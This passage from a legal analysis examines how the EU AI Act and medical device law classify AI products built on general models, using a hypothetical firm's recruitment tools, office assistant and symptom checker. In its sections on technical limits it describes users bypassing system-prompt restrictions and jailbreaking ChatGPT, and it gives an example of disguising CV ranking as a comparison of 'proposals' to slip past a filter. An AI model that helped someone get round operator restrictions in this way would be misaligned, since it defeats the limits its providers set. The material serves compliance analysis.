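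The CV question tool is the hardest of the four to classify because the draft has no close equivalent. In Fernhill's favour, the European Commission says that software that only presents facts, such as an unaltered employment history, may fall outside the listed use. But the Commission calls the benefits tool preparatory partly because it does not analyse individual cases. A tool that answers questions about one person's CV arguably does. Fernhill's best argument is that finding and quoting a fact stated in the CV is a narrow procedural task.

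That argument covers a question such as "When did her nursing licence expire?" but not "Does she have enough experience to run a ward?", which requires an evaluation. Fernhill should therefore instruct the model to decline questions about suitability and keep such questions out of its sales demonstrations. If the website invites recruiters to ask who is right for the job, evaluating candidates is part of the intended purpose, regardless of the system prompt.

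The ranker is clearly high-risk. Evaluating candidates is a listed use, and the ranker's scores rule out exemption under conditions (a) and (d). It also profiles applicants, which rules out exemption under any other condition. Calling the ranking a "suggested reading order" would not change this, because the European Commission counts prioritising some applicants as influencing the decision. The jobseekers' version is not high-risk, because its users control it and its recommendations go only to them. That reasoning would not hold if Fernhill sold the version to an employment agency. The draft classes an agency's system as high-risk if it ranks candidates for vacancies or suggests vacancies to jobseekers, since it affects which jobs people hear about and which employers hear about them.

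Whether the agent is high-risk depends on who chooses the applicants. The European Commission exempts software that only schedules interviews, even if it also handles requests for a sign-language interpreter or a longer appointment. Shortlisting counts as selection, so a product that both shortlists and schedules is high-risk as a whole under the rule on combined systems.

An instruction can also require the agent to select candidates without saying so. If 40 people apply and Fernhill tells the agent to "fill Thursday's ten interview slots", the agent has to decide which 30 to leave out. To stay within the exemption, Fernhill should use the system prompt to give the agent a list of candidates a recruiter has already chosen and tell it to ask the recruiter if there are too few slots. Fernhill should still expect questions, because the draft specifically mentions agents where it rules out the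 exemption for parts of larger systems.

### How consistently people classify

There is little evidence that careful readers will usually reach the same answer, though these examples might suggest it. Most studies have not measured agreement between people classifying the same product.

In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, the German organisation appliedAI published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. It classified about a hundred systems and found 18% high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been between 18% and 58%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) filter, and that some classifications were unclear partly because there was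 too little information about the system.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe has since studied 628 German AI startups under the adopted Act. In *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, it classified each startup's highest-risk use with a combination of legal expertise, a language model and manual checks. It could not conclusively classify 69 of them, or 11%. Of the other 559, it found 25.4% high-risk, 26.3% subject only to transparency duties and 48.3% low-risk. Depending on the 69 unresolved cases, between 23% and 34% of all the startups would be high-risk. This range is much narrower than in 2023, but the samples differ, and one team's confidence in its classifications does not show that another team would agree with them.

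The most direct test of agreement covers only two products. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems. All five considered a CV-ranking tool high-risk. They disagreed about software that outlines structures in medical scans and also predicts statistics about the patient's body. Three called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell. The researchers had chosen this software because its classification was open to dispute.

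The unanimous result may overstate how easy the ranking tool was to classify. The experts' workbooks also contained draft requirements based on Articles 9 to 15, which apply only to high-risk systems, so the experts could have guessed the expected answer. The documentation was also incomplete. The researchers' software looked for 44 facts relevant to classification and could not fill in 38 of them for the ranking tool.

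*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied 78 employees of one large industrial company as they classified their own systems with a web tool that turned the Act into a series of questions. Employees whose systems had a clear purpose answered with more confidence, while those whose systems had many functions or were still in development often struggled. When asked about prohibited practices, several people considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, which often led them to the wrong category. The study measured difficulty and confidence, so it does not show how often two employees would have classified the same system differently.

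Language models classify products fairly well when someone has already described the product. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) gave a model each system's role, domain, type, input data and intended use. The model found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. It had more trouble separating limited-risk from minimal-risk systems, which the Act defines less clearly. But much of the difficulty in classifying a wrapper is establishing its intended use, which this test supplied in the prompt.

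Models and people can also disagree about the filter itself. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) tested eight AI assistants on 110 questions about the Act in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* The question the assistants failed most often was whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. They failed it in 45 of 48 judgements, under a marking scheme that required a clear "no" and rejected "not necessarily". A similar question about detecting decision patterns produced 43 failures.

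Virgolin and colleagues accept that these results may partly reflect the annotator's preference for decisive answers. "Not necessarily" is the better legal answer, because a system that structures information is still high-risk if it also profiles people, and one that detects decision patterns needs proper human review to qualify for the exemption. A provider who relied on the benchmark's "no" could fail to check these conditions.

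Legal experts differ on related questions too. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three experts reviewed each excerpt of technical documentation and judged whether the system it described complied with the Act. Their agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For one credit-scoring system's risk management, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5. Compliance leaves more room for judgement than classification does, so the 0.651 figure is at most a rough guide to how far experts would agree on classification.

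None of these studies had several lawyers independently classify a large set of products under the final Act. Such a study would be fairly cheap, and most useful if it focused on products like Fernhill's question tool. Until one is done, it is reasonable to expect lawyers to agree well on obvious rankers and much less on products that extract, summarise or answer questions.

### Final guidelines and application dates

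Better examples could reduce the disagreement, but the European Commission's guidelines are late. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and the Commission published the draft on 19 May. It extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year, as the compliance firm Secure Privacy reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. A search in early December 2026 found no adopted version. Fernhill should record which version of the guidelines it used and check its classifications again when the final text appears. The filter examples are the most likely to affect its products.

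IAPP says the delay played a key role in speeding up Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for Article 6(1) systems by a year, to 2 August 2028. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) says the Act's transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2026.

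Products already on the market may get more time. Under Article 111(2), as the European Commission described it in May, the high-risk rules apply to systems released before 2 August 2026 only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes. The Commission wrote this before the amendment took effect, so Fernhill should check the cut-off date in the amended Article. It should also be careful about relying on the exception for a product it often changes, because a change such as turning an old field extractor into a ranker would be hard to dismiss as insignificant.

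## Deciding whether a general assistant is high-risk, and excluding uses

Fernhill can compare the declared use of each of its four recruitment products with Annex III, but a general assistant has no single declared use. Suppose Fernhill also sells an office assistant that drafts emails, analyses spreadsheets and answers whatever else its customers' staff ask. It can rank applicants about as well as the dedicated ranker, because both run on the same model. Whether the assistant is high-risk depends largely on how Fernhill presents it and which uses the firm excludes.

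### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

In paragraph 12 of its draft, the European Commission starts with the provider's documents for such products: instructions for use, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. Article 3(12) does not mention contracts or usage policies, though they can probably count as the provider's "statements".

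Paragraph 12 applies if these documents present the system "as broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". The system must be broad in both contexts and functions, which helps makers of simple products. The office assistant meets this test. Any office can use Fernhill's summariser, but it has only two functions, so it probably falls outside the paragraph.

For a general assistant to be high-risk, its documents must also fail to "consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses". The Commission wants limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". A provider would not meet this standard by just asking customers to use the assistant responsibly, because that is not concrete, or by putting a precise ban only in the terms of service, because that would not cover all the materials.

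If Fernhill presents the assistant this broadly and sets no consistent limits, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", and the assistant is high-risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) describes the rule more softly, saying that the purpose "may potentially be deemed" to include such uses. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) is closer to the text. It calls the rule effectively a presumption, which a provider avoids by clearly excluding the uses in all relevant documents. The Commission does not mention an exception based on actual use, so the rule could apparently apply to Fernhill even if its logs showed that no customer had ever used the assistant to rank an applicant.

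The Commission adds that the rule applies "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. It also rejects disclaimers that the rest of the provider's material contradicts. If Fernhill's terms forbade using the assistant for recruitment, but its website featured an HR manager who had used it to cut 300 CVs to ten, the ban would not keep the assistant out of the high-risk category.

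Paragraph 12 is compatible with the Commission's statement that foreseeable misuse is always outside the intended purpose, as long as the provider's exclusion decides whether a use is part of that purpose or misuse. Ranking applicants is part of the purpose of an assistant that Fernhill sells for everything, but it is misuse if Fernhill clearly excludes such work, even if the customer's behaviour is equally predictable in both cases.

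The guidelines will not be binding, but Jones Day expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

### The dispute over purpose and capability

In its September 2026 paper, BSA argues that paragraph 12 turns a test of purpose into a test of capability. A general-purpose system can serve many purposes, and no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. If providers must do so to avoid high-risk status, nearly every general assistant is high-risk, and the Act's distinction between general-purpose and high-risk systems disappears. BSA wants the Commission to delete the wording about feasible and foreseeable uses.

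Abel Dantas considers this a straw man. He represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, a group of outside experts that advises the Commission. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, he writes that a system becomes high-risk under paragraph 12 when its provider presents it as able to do anything and does not genuinely limit the high-risk uses. He adds that providers can set such limits, since they already train models to refuse requests for instructions on making bombs or bioweapons.

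Dantas describes the text more accurately. BSA writes as if a provider had to prevent every high-risk use, whereas the Commission refers to limits that the provider describes in its materials. BSA's proposed deletion would also change little, because the preceding sentence would still cover a broadly marketed assistant with no exclusions. It might even deprive providers of a useful argument that a particular use is not feasible with their product.

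But Dantas also slips into a capability test. He writes that the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do not cover "any model that exists today", because today's models will do high-risk work if asked. In fact, those rules apply however customers use the models. If a product were high-risk just because its model will rank applicants if asked, BSA's complaint would be correct.

BSA is also right to worry about the practical effect. Vendors market general assistants for a broad range of tasks, and current models can do most of the office work that Annex III covers. Almost every such assistant will therefore meet the paragraph's other conditions, so its classification will depend on whether an authority accepts the vendor's exclusions.

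### Earlier negotiations and other positions

The EU's legislators considered classifying general-purpose systems more directly. According to SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, member states' governments proposed applying certain high-risk requirements to these systems, and a separate implementing act would specify how.

Documents obtained by Perrigo (2023) for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* show that OpenAI opposed automatic classification as high-risk. In a white paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, the company wrote that GPT-3 was not "by itself" high-risk but had capabilities that others could use for high-risk purposes. It described its safeguards against misuse and appeared to suggest that they should be enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Google and Microsoft had argued that the strictest duties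 should fall on companies that explicitly set out to apply AI to a high-risk use.

Civil society groups were sceptical. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI was in effect asking officials to trust it to regulate itself. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, warned in its *recommendations ahead of third trilogue* (2023) that the Act would hardly regulate ChatGPT if rules on generative AI covered only high-risk uses.

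The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. The final Act instead has separate duties for general-purpose models. This history supports BSA's view that capability alone cannot be the test, but it does not show that a provider can advertise an assistant for all work and disclaim responsibility for the high-risk part.

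The sides in 2026 are similar. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reports that business groups fear the draft could classify general-purpose AI as high-risk. Dantas says that the large model providers have made this argument in the consultation, and that OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic all belong to the Advisory Forum. According to CADE, CDT Europe points out that general-purpose models may become high-risk on deployment even if the original provider did not intend it, and wants the Commission to specify when the deployer then takes on the provider's duties.

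### What the Act itself supports

Article 3(12) refers to the use a provider intends "as specified" in its materials. If Fernhill advertises its assistant for "every task in your office", it has arguably specified uses that include shortlisting applicants. If it advertises help with "writing and analysis", that inference is weaker, because the customer has to make the connection to hiring. Paragraph 12 stays close to the Act when a provider claims its product suits every use, but goes beyond it when the provider's claim is only vague.

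Recital 85, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, partly supports both sides. According to the recital, general-purpose systems may be used as high-risk systems by themselves or as components of other high-risk systems. The words "by themselves" support the Commission, since they cover an assistant that nobody has rebuilt. But under the recital, providers of general-purpose systems should also cooperate with the providers of the resulting high-risk systems, which supports BSA's view that the provider of the high-risk system will often be someone else.

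Article 75(2), as adopted in 2024, concerns general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the Act, it must cooperate with the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to evaluate the system. The legislators used this capability test to decide when authorities must work together. If the same capability automatically made a system high-risk, they could have written "high-risk general-purpose systems". The provision is still consistent with an assistant being high-risk as sold, because an authority may investigate it before any deployer has modified it.

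The change-of-purpose rule in Article 25 also implies that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk when the provider releases them. BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), its July response to the Commission, goes further and treats any high-risk use by a customer as a change of purpose. That cannot be right when the vendor advertised the use, because the customer has not changed the purpose.

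On the best reading, therefore, high-risk uses can fall within the intended purpose because a provider claims its product suits every use, but not merely because the model can perform them. The Commission could make this clearer by stating that feasibility and foreseeability help interpret what a provider has said but are not a separate test.

### Comply, exclude or sell something narrower

Fernhill could accept that its office assistant is high-risk and comply. This would be hard because the Act's requirements depend on the intended purpose, which would include grading students, assessing borrowers and ranking applicants. Fernhill would need evidence that the assistant performs acceptably at each of these tasks, and much of it would have to come from the model's developer. Its customers would also become deployers of a high-risk system. Article 26 would require them to arrange human oversight,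 keep logs and, if they are employers, inform their workers before using the assistant at work. Offices that only want help with emails might reasonably choose another product to avoid these duties.

Fernhill could instead exclude the high-risk uses and keep the rest, though it would sell less to HR departments, schools and lenders. "Not for high-risk uses under the AI Act" would be short but not very concrete, since few office workers know which uses those are. A usable exclusion for hiring might read, "Do not use this product to filter, score, rank or compare job applicants, even if a person makes the final decision." Fernhill would need similar sentences for credit, public benefits, student assessment and the other relevant uses in Annex III.

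The third choice is a narrower product, such as an assistant that only summarises contracts and answers questions about them. Paragraph 12 would not apply, because Fernhill would not be presenting the product as useful for a generality of functions. ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), a response from a trade association for small technology developers, asks the Commission to confirm that a clearly limited product does not become high-risk because of the wider capabilities of its underlying model. It also asks for practical guidance on documenting the limits. The Commission should be able to agree to the confirmation, since the request follows paragraph 12 almost word for word.

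A firm can combine these choices. Dantas suggests complying only for the high-risk parts. Fernhill could sell a separate recruitment edition that has passed a conformity assessment, and exclude hiring from its general assistant. The two editions should have their own names, instructions and system prompts. Putting a "hiring mode" inside the general assistant would make it harder for Fernhill to argue that the assistant excludes hiring.

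The narrow product is probably the safest choice for a firm with four employees. A large developer has more reason to keep a general assistant and pay for exclusions that work.

### Ways to exclude a use

Fernhill has five main ways to exclude hiring from the office assistant.

| Method | What Fernhill would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Forbid the use in its terms and usage policy | Fernhill may never learn of a breach |
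| Marketing and instructions | State the limit wherever it describes the product, and remove hiring examples | A customer can ignore the limit |
| System prompt | Tell the model to decline to assess applicants | A user can rephrase the request or override the instruction |
| Trained refusal or filter | Use a model trained to refuse, or software that blocks such requests | It may also block legitimate requests |
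| Customer checks | Ask buyers what they plan to do, and investigate suspicious accounts | Ordinary employers also hire people, and checking their use may mean reading their data |

The Commission's draft mainly concerns the first two methods, because it calls for providers to describe limits but doesn't cover enforcing them technically. Some commentators expect more. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, another law firm's briefing, warns that contractual exclusions need "coherent operational substance". Freshfields says that a provider's description of a system will not protect the provider if the system works differently in practice.

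These warnings are sensible even though they go beyond the text of paragraph 12. An authority will find a ban on ranking applicants more convincing if the assistant also declines to rank them, and less convincing if it comes with a "compare candidates" button or a connection to a recruitment database, since these features are part of how Fernhill positions the product. But if an exclusion had to stop every determined customer, BSA's objection that prevention is impossible would be valid.

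Because a system prompt does not count as instructions for use, Fernhill should also state the restriction in the instructions its customers receive.

BSA asks the Commission for examples of contracts and product documents that limit high-risk uses well enough. Such examples would help vendors and authorities. BSA also proposes that a system should not count as high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as "not specifically developed/designed" for high-risk uses. The Commission should reject this wording, because it is true of almost every general assistant and does not exclude any use. A vendor could use it and still encourage employers to rank job applicants with its assistant.

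### What developers forbid and what they advertise

The large developers' usage policies mostly attach conditions to uses in hiring and credit instead of excluding them. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, education, housing, credit and insurance. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI similarly bars certain automated decisions in areas such as employment and finance unless a human supervises them.

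Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 lists CV screening, hiring tools and decisions about creditworthiness among high-risk uses. It permits them if a qualified professional reviews the output and the business discloses that it uses AI. When it updated the policy, Anthropic said these conditions apply to consumer-facing uses and not to dealings between businesses.

Such policies may reduce harm, but they would probably fail as exclusions under paragraph 12, because in the Commission's view human review does not change a system's intended purpose. A policy that permits ranking with human review could even count against the vendor, because it shows that the vendor considered and accepted the use. Developers wrote these policies for customers worldwide and revise them often, so a firm building on their models should check the current version and any separate EU terms.

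DLA Piper observes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly promote it for HR, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, and doubts that an exclusion in their terms of service would be enough.

An authority would still have to examine what each advertisement promotes. Annex III covers legal research on behalf of a court, but not ordinary research by a law firm. An advertisement that shows an HR manager drafting a job description from a list of agreed duties may describe an exempt task. If the manager instead asks the assistant which of six applicants to interview, the advertisement promotes a high-risk use. A vendor can therefore keep a web page for HR customers if its examples show no high-risk uses and the page repeats the exclusion.

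### Whether technical limits hold

Dantas's comparison with bomb-making shows that developers can restrict a model, but he overstates how well the restrictions work when he says that nobody can get such instructions out of ChatGPT. OpenAI made a milder claim to EU officials in March 2023, saying it could adjust a model's instructions so that the model refused to explain how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo notes that researchers had got around ChatGPT's safeguards with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks.

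Better filters can make such attacks much harder. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic added software that screened a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material, mainly about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the software cut the share of successful jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary user traffic and increased the computing needed by 23.7%.

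Hiring would be harder to filter than requests for detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for those instructions, so a filter can rely largely on the content of the request. A request to compare a CV with a vacancy could come from an employer, whose use the draft treats as high-risk, or from a jobseeker, whose use it does not. The model may see the same two documents in both cases. An employer can also get around a filter by removing the names, calling the CVs "proposals" and asking which one best meets the brief.

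Even a fairly accurate filter could annoy many customers. Suppose Fernhill's assistant receives a million requests a month and 1% of them are for excluded work. A filter that catches 90% of the excluded requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 9,000 requests correctly and 9,900 by mistake, and would let 1,000 excluded requests through. Fernhill could loosen the filter to please its customers, but the assistant would then rank more applicants, a use nobody had tested it for.

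Instructions in a system prompt take less work to add but are less reliable. In *OffTopicEval* (2025), Lei, Gumma and colleagues gave 20 openly available models specific jobs and tested whether they accepted relevant requests and refused irrelevant ones. The best model scored about 80% on a combined measure of both abilities, and the Llama 3 family about 24%. Adding a reminder of the system prompt improved the results considerably, by 41% for one Llama model. A wrapper maker can add such a reminder without retraining the model.

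The experiment shows that a model's general ability poorly predicts whether it will stay within an assigned job. The models tested are now more than a year old, so their scores should not be used as failure rates for current products. Fernhill's problem may be harder than the one the researchers set, because comparing CVs closely resembles the document work an office assistant is supposed to do.

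Fernhill can measure this on its product before release. It could write several hundred permitted requests, including genuine questions from jobseekers, and several hundred excluded ones, including disguised rankings, then record how many excluded requests the assistant answers and how many permitted ones it refuses. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt, and keep the results with its written description of the intended purpose.

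## Classifying health software in Europe

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses has no general entry for medical diagnosis, so the status of Fernhill's symptom checker under the Act depends mainly on medical device law. Fernhill has to work out whether the checker is a medical device and, if so, its risk class.

### When software is a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a listed medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Article 2(12) defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer states in the label, instructions, promotional and sales material, and clinical evaluation. The AI Act defines intended purpose similarly but also includes statements in the technical documentation.

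The Court of Justice ruled on the role of intended use in *Brain Products* (C-219/11). The Dutch company BioSemi sold ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012), researchers used it to study cognition. BioSemi stated on its website that the system was not designed for medical uses. A competitor, Brain Products, argued that ActiveTwo needed certification as a medical device regardless of its intended use. Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole* reports that two German courts dismissed the claim before a third asked the Court of Justice for a ruling.

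The Court held that the directive then in force did not cover a product whose manufacturer did not intend a medical purpose, even though the text favored Brain Products by listing the investigation of a physiological process among a device's purposes.

*Snitem* (C-329/16) applied this test to software. France required national certification for programs that help doctors prescribe medicines. The trade body Snitem and Philips France objected that some of these programs already had a CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU requirements and allows its sale throughout the Union. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) quotes a recital under which general-purpose software is not a medical device merely because people use it in healthcare. The manufacturer's purpose must be "specifically medical".

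A program that compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering, to detect interactions or excessive doses, has a medical purpose even if it never acts on the body itself. Software is not a medical device if it only stores or transmits records, gives a drug's generic name, or repeats the contraindications from the drug's leaflet. If a product has several modules, only the medical ones need a CE mark, and the manufacturer has to identify where they begin and end.

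In July 2026 the Court added a requirement in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24) that a product be objectively capable of a medical function, which the blank hospital wristbands in that case were not. The manufacturer had advertised the wristbands with statistics on medication errors. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) explains that the Court disregarded such material because it did not describe the wristbands' purpose, which was to identify patients.

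Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools?* (2026) argues that the function test also stops manufacturers from avoiding the rules by not mentioning a medical purpose. Bird & Bird's *Is Your Healthcare AI Tool a Medical Device?* warns that calling a tool administrative does not exempt it if it supports diagnosis. But if a device needs both a medical purpose and a medical function, the function alone cannot be enough. The warning still holds for most products, because a firm can hardly tell people how to use a symptom checker without describing a medical use.

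The function test is less useful for a general assistant, which passes easily because it can suggest a diagnosis for whatever symptoms a user types in. The assistant's regulatory status therefore depends almost entirely on what its manufacturer says about it.

### The 2025 guidance and Rule 11

The main guidance on these questions is MDCG 2019-11, a non-binding document from a group of national authorities that the Commission chairs. The group revised it in June 2025, and Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found clarifications but no substantive changes. One clarification was to mention AI expressly in the scope.

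Under the May 2025 working draft of the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), a program is a device only if it does more with data than store, transmit or simply search it, does so for the benefit of individual patients, and has a medical purpose. Accessories and software that drives hardware are exceptions to this test. A search that uses natural language processing is no longer a "simple search" if it contributes to a medical purpose, which matters for wrappers that retrieve patient records. Fernhill should check the published version before relying on the draft's wording.

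The risk of harm affects only a device's class, not whether software counts as a device. The classes run from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk). Rule 11 of the MDR puts software in class IIa if it provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or IIb if changes in vital signs could mean immediate danger. All other device software is in class I.

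The draft guidance turns the part of Rule 11 on diagnosis and treatment into a table, which it offers as an illustration:

| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Software that diagnoses acute stroke from images is in class III, and software that scores depression from a patient's reported symptoms is in class IIb. A program that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor is in class IIa, because the group considers that it merely informs the decision. That classification seems lenient for a ranked list of cancer treatments. Very little software is in class I, though the draft puts a fertility app there.

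### From device class to the AI Act

Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes a system high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The MDR is one of those laws. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) explains that manufacturers can certify only class I devices themselves, and that higher classes need a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the manufacturer's evidence. An AI symptom checker in class IIa is therefore high-risk under Article 6(1), while one in class I is not. Annex III separately covers emergency patient triage, so a class I checker sold to emergency departments could still be high-risk.

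The European Commission writes in its draft guidelines on Annex I that the AI Act builds on the risk classes in product law and does not change them. The draft mentions medical devices only in its list of covered products, so it does not help with Rule 11. Most of it is about safety components, which are parts that prevent harm or whose failure would endanger health, safety or property. That is relevant to AI inside a ventilator, but a symptom checker sold on its own is itself the product, so it can be high-risk without being a safety component.

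The 2026 amendment to the AI Act changed this link less for medical devices than for machinery. Cooley reports that an AI function that only assists users or optimises performance no longer automatically triggers high-risk duties if its failure poses no health or safety risk. The amendment also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly, but Cooley reports no such move for medical devices.

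The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would move the device rules to Section B as well. The European Parliament backed the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network, but Osborne Clarke still described changes to the device rules as pending at the end of July.

Under the proposal, a class IIa symptom checker would still be classified as high-risk, because Article 6(1) also applies to Section B products. But the Act's requirements for high-risk systems would not apply unless the Commission extended specific ones to devices, as Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains. Stephen Gilbert, a researcher on medical device regulation, told Medical Device Network that it was uncertain when, how or even whether all of them would apply to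 devices. He expects a "disorderly transition".

The proposal would also rewrite Rule 11 so that class I becomes the starting point. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) predicts that this will let more software into class I. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts that almost all of it will stay in class IIa or above. The wording quoted by COCIR, a trade association for medical technology companies, supports the second view because it assigns software for critical, serious and even non-serious situations to class IIa or higher.

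COCIR also objects that the proposed classes depend on whether software "drives" or "informs" clinical management, because a manufacturer could choose its class through wording. It would prefer to base the class on whether a health professional oversees the output, which is easier to check. But its version would put software for non-serious conditions in class I even with no professional involved, and a headache that a user enters into a symptom checker may turn out to be serious. Software wrongly placed in class I would also fall outside Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

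### Three products on one model

Suppose Fernhill sells a general assistant, a note-taking tool for doctors and a symptom checker, all built on the same model.

The general assistant also answers health questions. An answer to "What causes anaemia?" is generic information, which does not benefit an individual patient as the guidance uses the phrase. If a user describes three weeks of exhaustion and asks what is wrong, the answer is individual, but the assistant is probably still not a device under *Snitem*, because Fernhill has not given it a specifically medical purpose. An advertisement that said "Upload your blood results and find out what is wrong" would change that, whatever disclaimer appeared below it.

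The Commission's proposed presumption about assistants sold for every use probably does not change this result. The presumption may bring Annex III uses within an assistant's intended purpose, but the Commission accepts that Article 6(1) does not extend product laws to products they don't already cover. A broadly advertised assistant could therefore be high-risk because it can rank job applicants, yet fall outside medical device law even though it can suggest diagnoses.

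The note-taking tool records a consultation and drafts the entry for the patient's file. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* says that such a tool may be administrative, even if it structures notes or drafts referral letters, depending on its claims and actual function. Heuking is more confident and treats automated documentation as archiving, collecting and transmitting data. That description is a stretch for a language model, because its summaries leave out information and can contain errors. A note that drops the word "not" before "allergic to penicillin" could seriously harm the patient. But the risk of harm does not make software a device, and producing a record is not in itself a medical purpose, so the tool probably falls outside the MDR.

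The software would become a device if Fernhill added "List possible drug interactions" to the system prompt, because the software in *Snitem* performed that function. Fernhill could put this function in a separate module with its own prompt, button and version number, and seek a CE mark only for that module. The draft guidance would still require Fernhill to assess any non-medical functions the module depends on. For example, if the interaction checker reads the patient's medicines from the AI-written note, the medical module's safety depends partly on the note's accuracy.

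The symptom checker is a medical device because it assesses individual users and Fernhill has to describe that use to sell it. Adding "This is not a diagnosis" would not change this. A version that worked only from laboratory results would probably come under the separate regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which has its own risk classes.

The checker's class depends on the conditions it covers. A version limited to mild skin irritation might stay in class IIa. If the checker accepts chest pain or sudden weakness on one side of the body, false reassurance could be fatal. In such a critical situation, triage points to class IIb, because the international definitions that COCIR quotes count it as driving clinical management. Naming the likely cause is closer to diagnosis and points to class III. Fernhill would need a notified body in any of these classes, and the checker would be high-risk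 under the AI Act.

### Whether medical chatbots need approval

Gilbert and co-authors argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that chatbots used in patient care are medical devices and need approval, and that the models of the time were too unreliable to get it. The argument is persuasive on patient safety, because a person with chest pain can get the same advice from a general assistant as from a dedicated symptom checker, and wrong advice is equally harmful from either. Exempting the assistant also rewards vagueness about intended use, because a firm that builds a careful checker for one condition has to pay a notified body to assess it, while the seller of a general assistant does not.

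The argument against classifying a general-purpose model by its users' questions relies on *Brain Products* and *Snitem*, which require the manufacturer to intend a medical purpose. If users' questions could establish that purpose, every capable general-purpose model would become a device, and its developer would need clinical evidence for any condition a user might mention. *Diagramm Halbach* also supports this argument. Sidley notes that the possibility of a hospital later printing patient data on the wristbands in that case did not affect their classification when sold, but also warns against drawing broad lessons about customised products.

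As the law stands, the case against classifying a general-purpose assistant as a medical device is stronger than the case for it if the developer makes no medical claims. The case against weakens once the developer promotes the assistant for interpreting symptoms or test results, and calling the product "general" should not then exempt it. Bringing assistants without such claims under device law would probably require new legislation, because the current definition of a device depends on what the manufacturer intends.

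The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency took a similar position in March 2023. It considered a language model unlikely to be a medical device if its developer offers it only for general purposes and makes no medical claims, but likely to be one if the developer adapts it for, or directs it towards, a medical purpose.

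## Classifying health software in the United States

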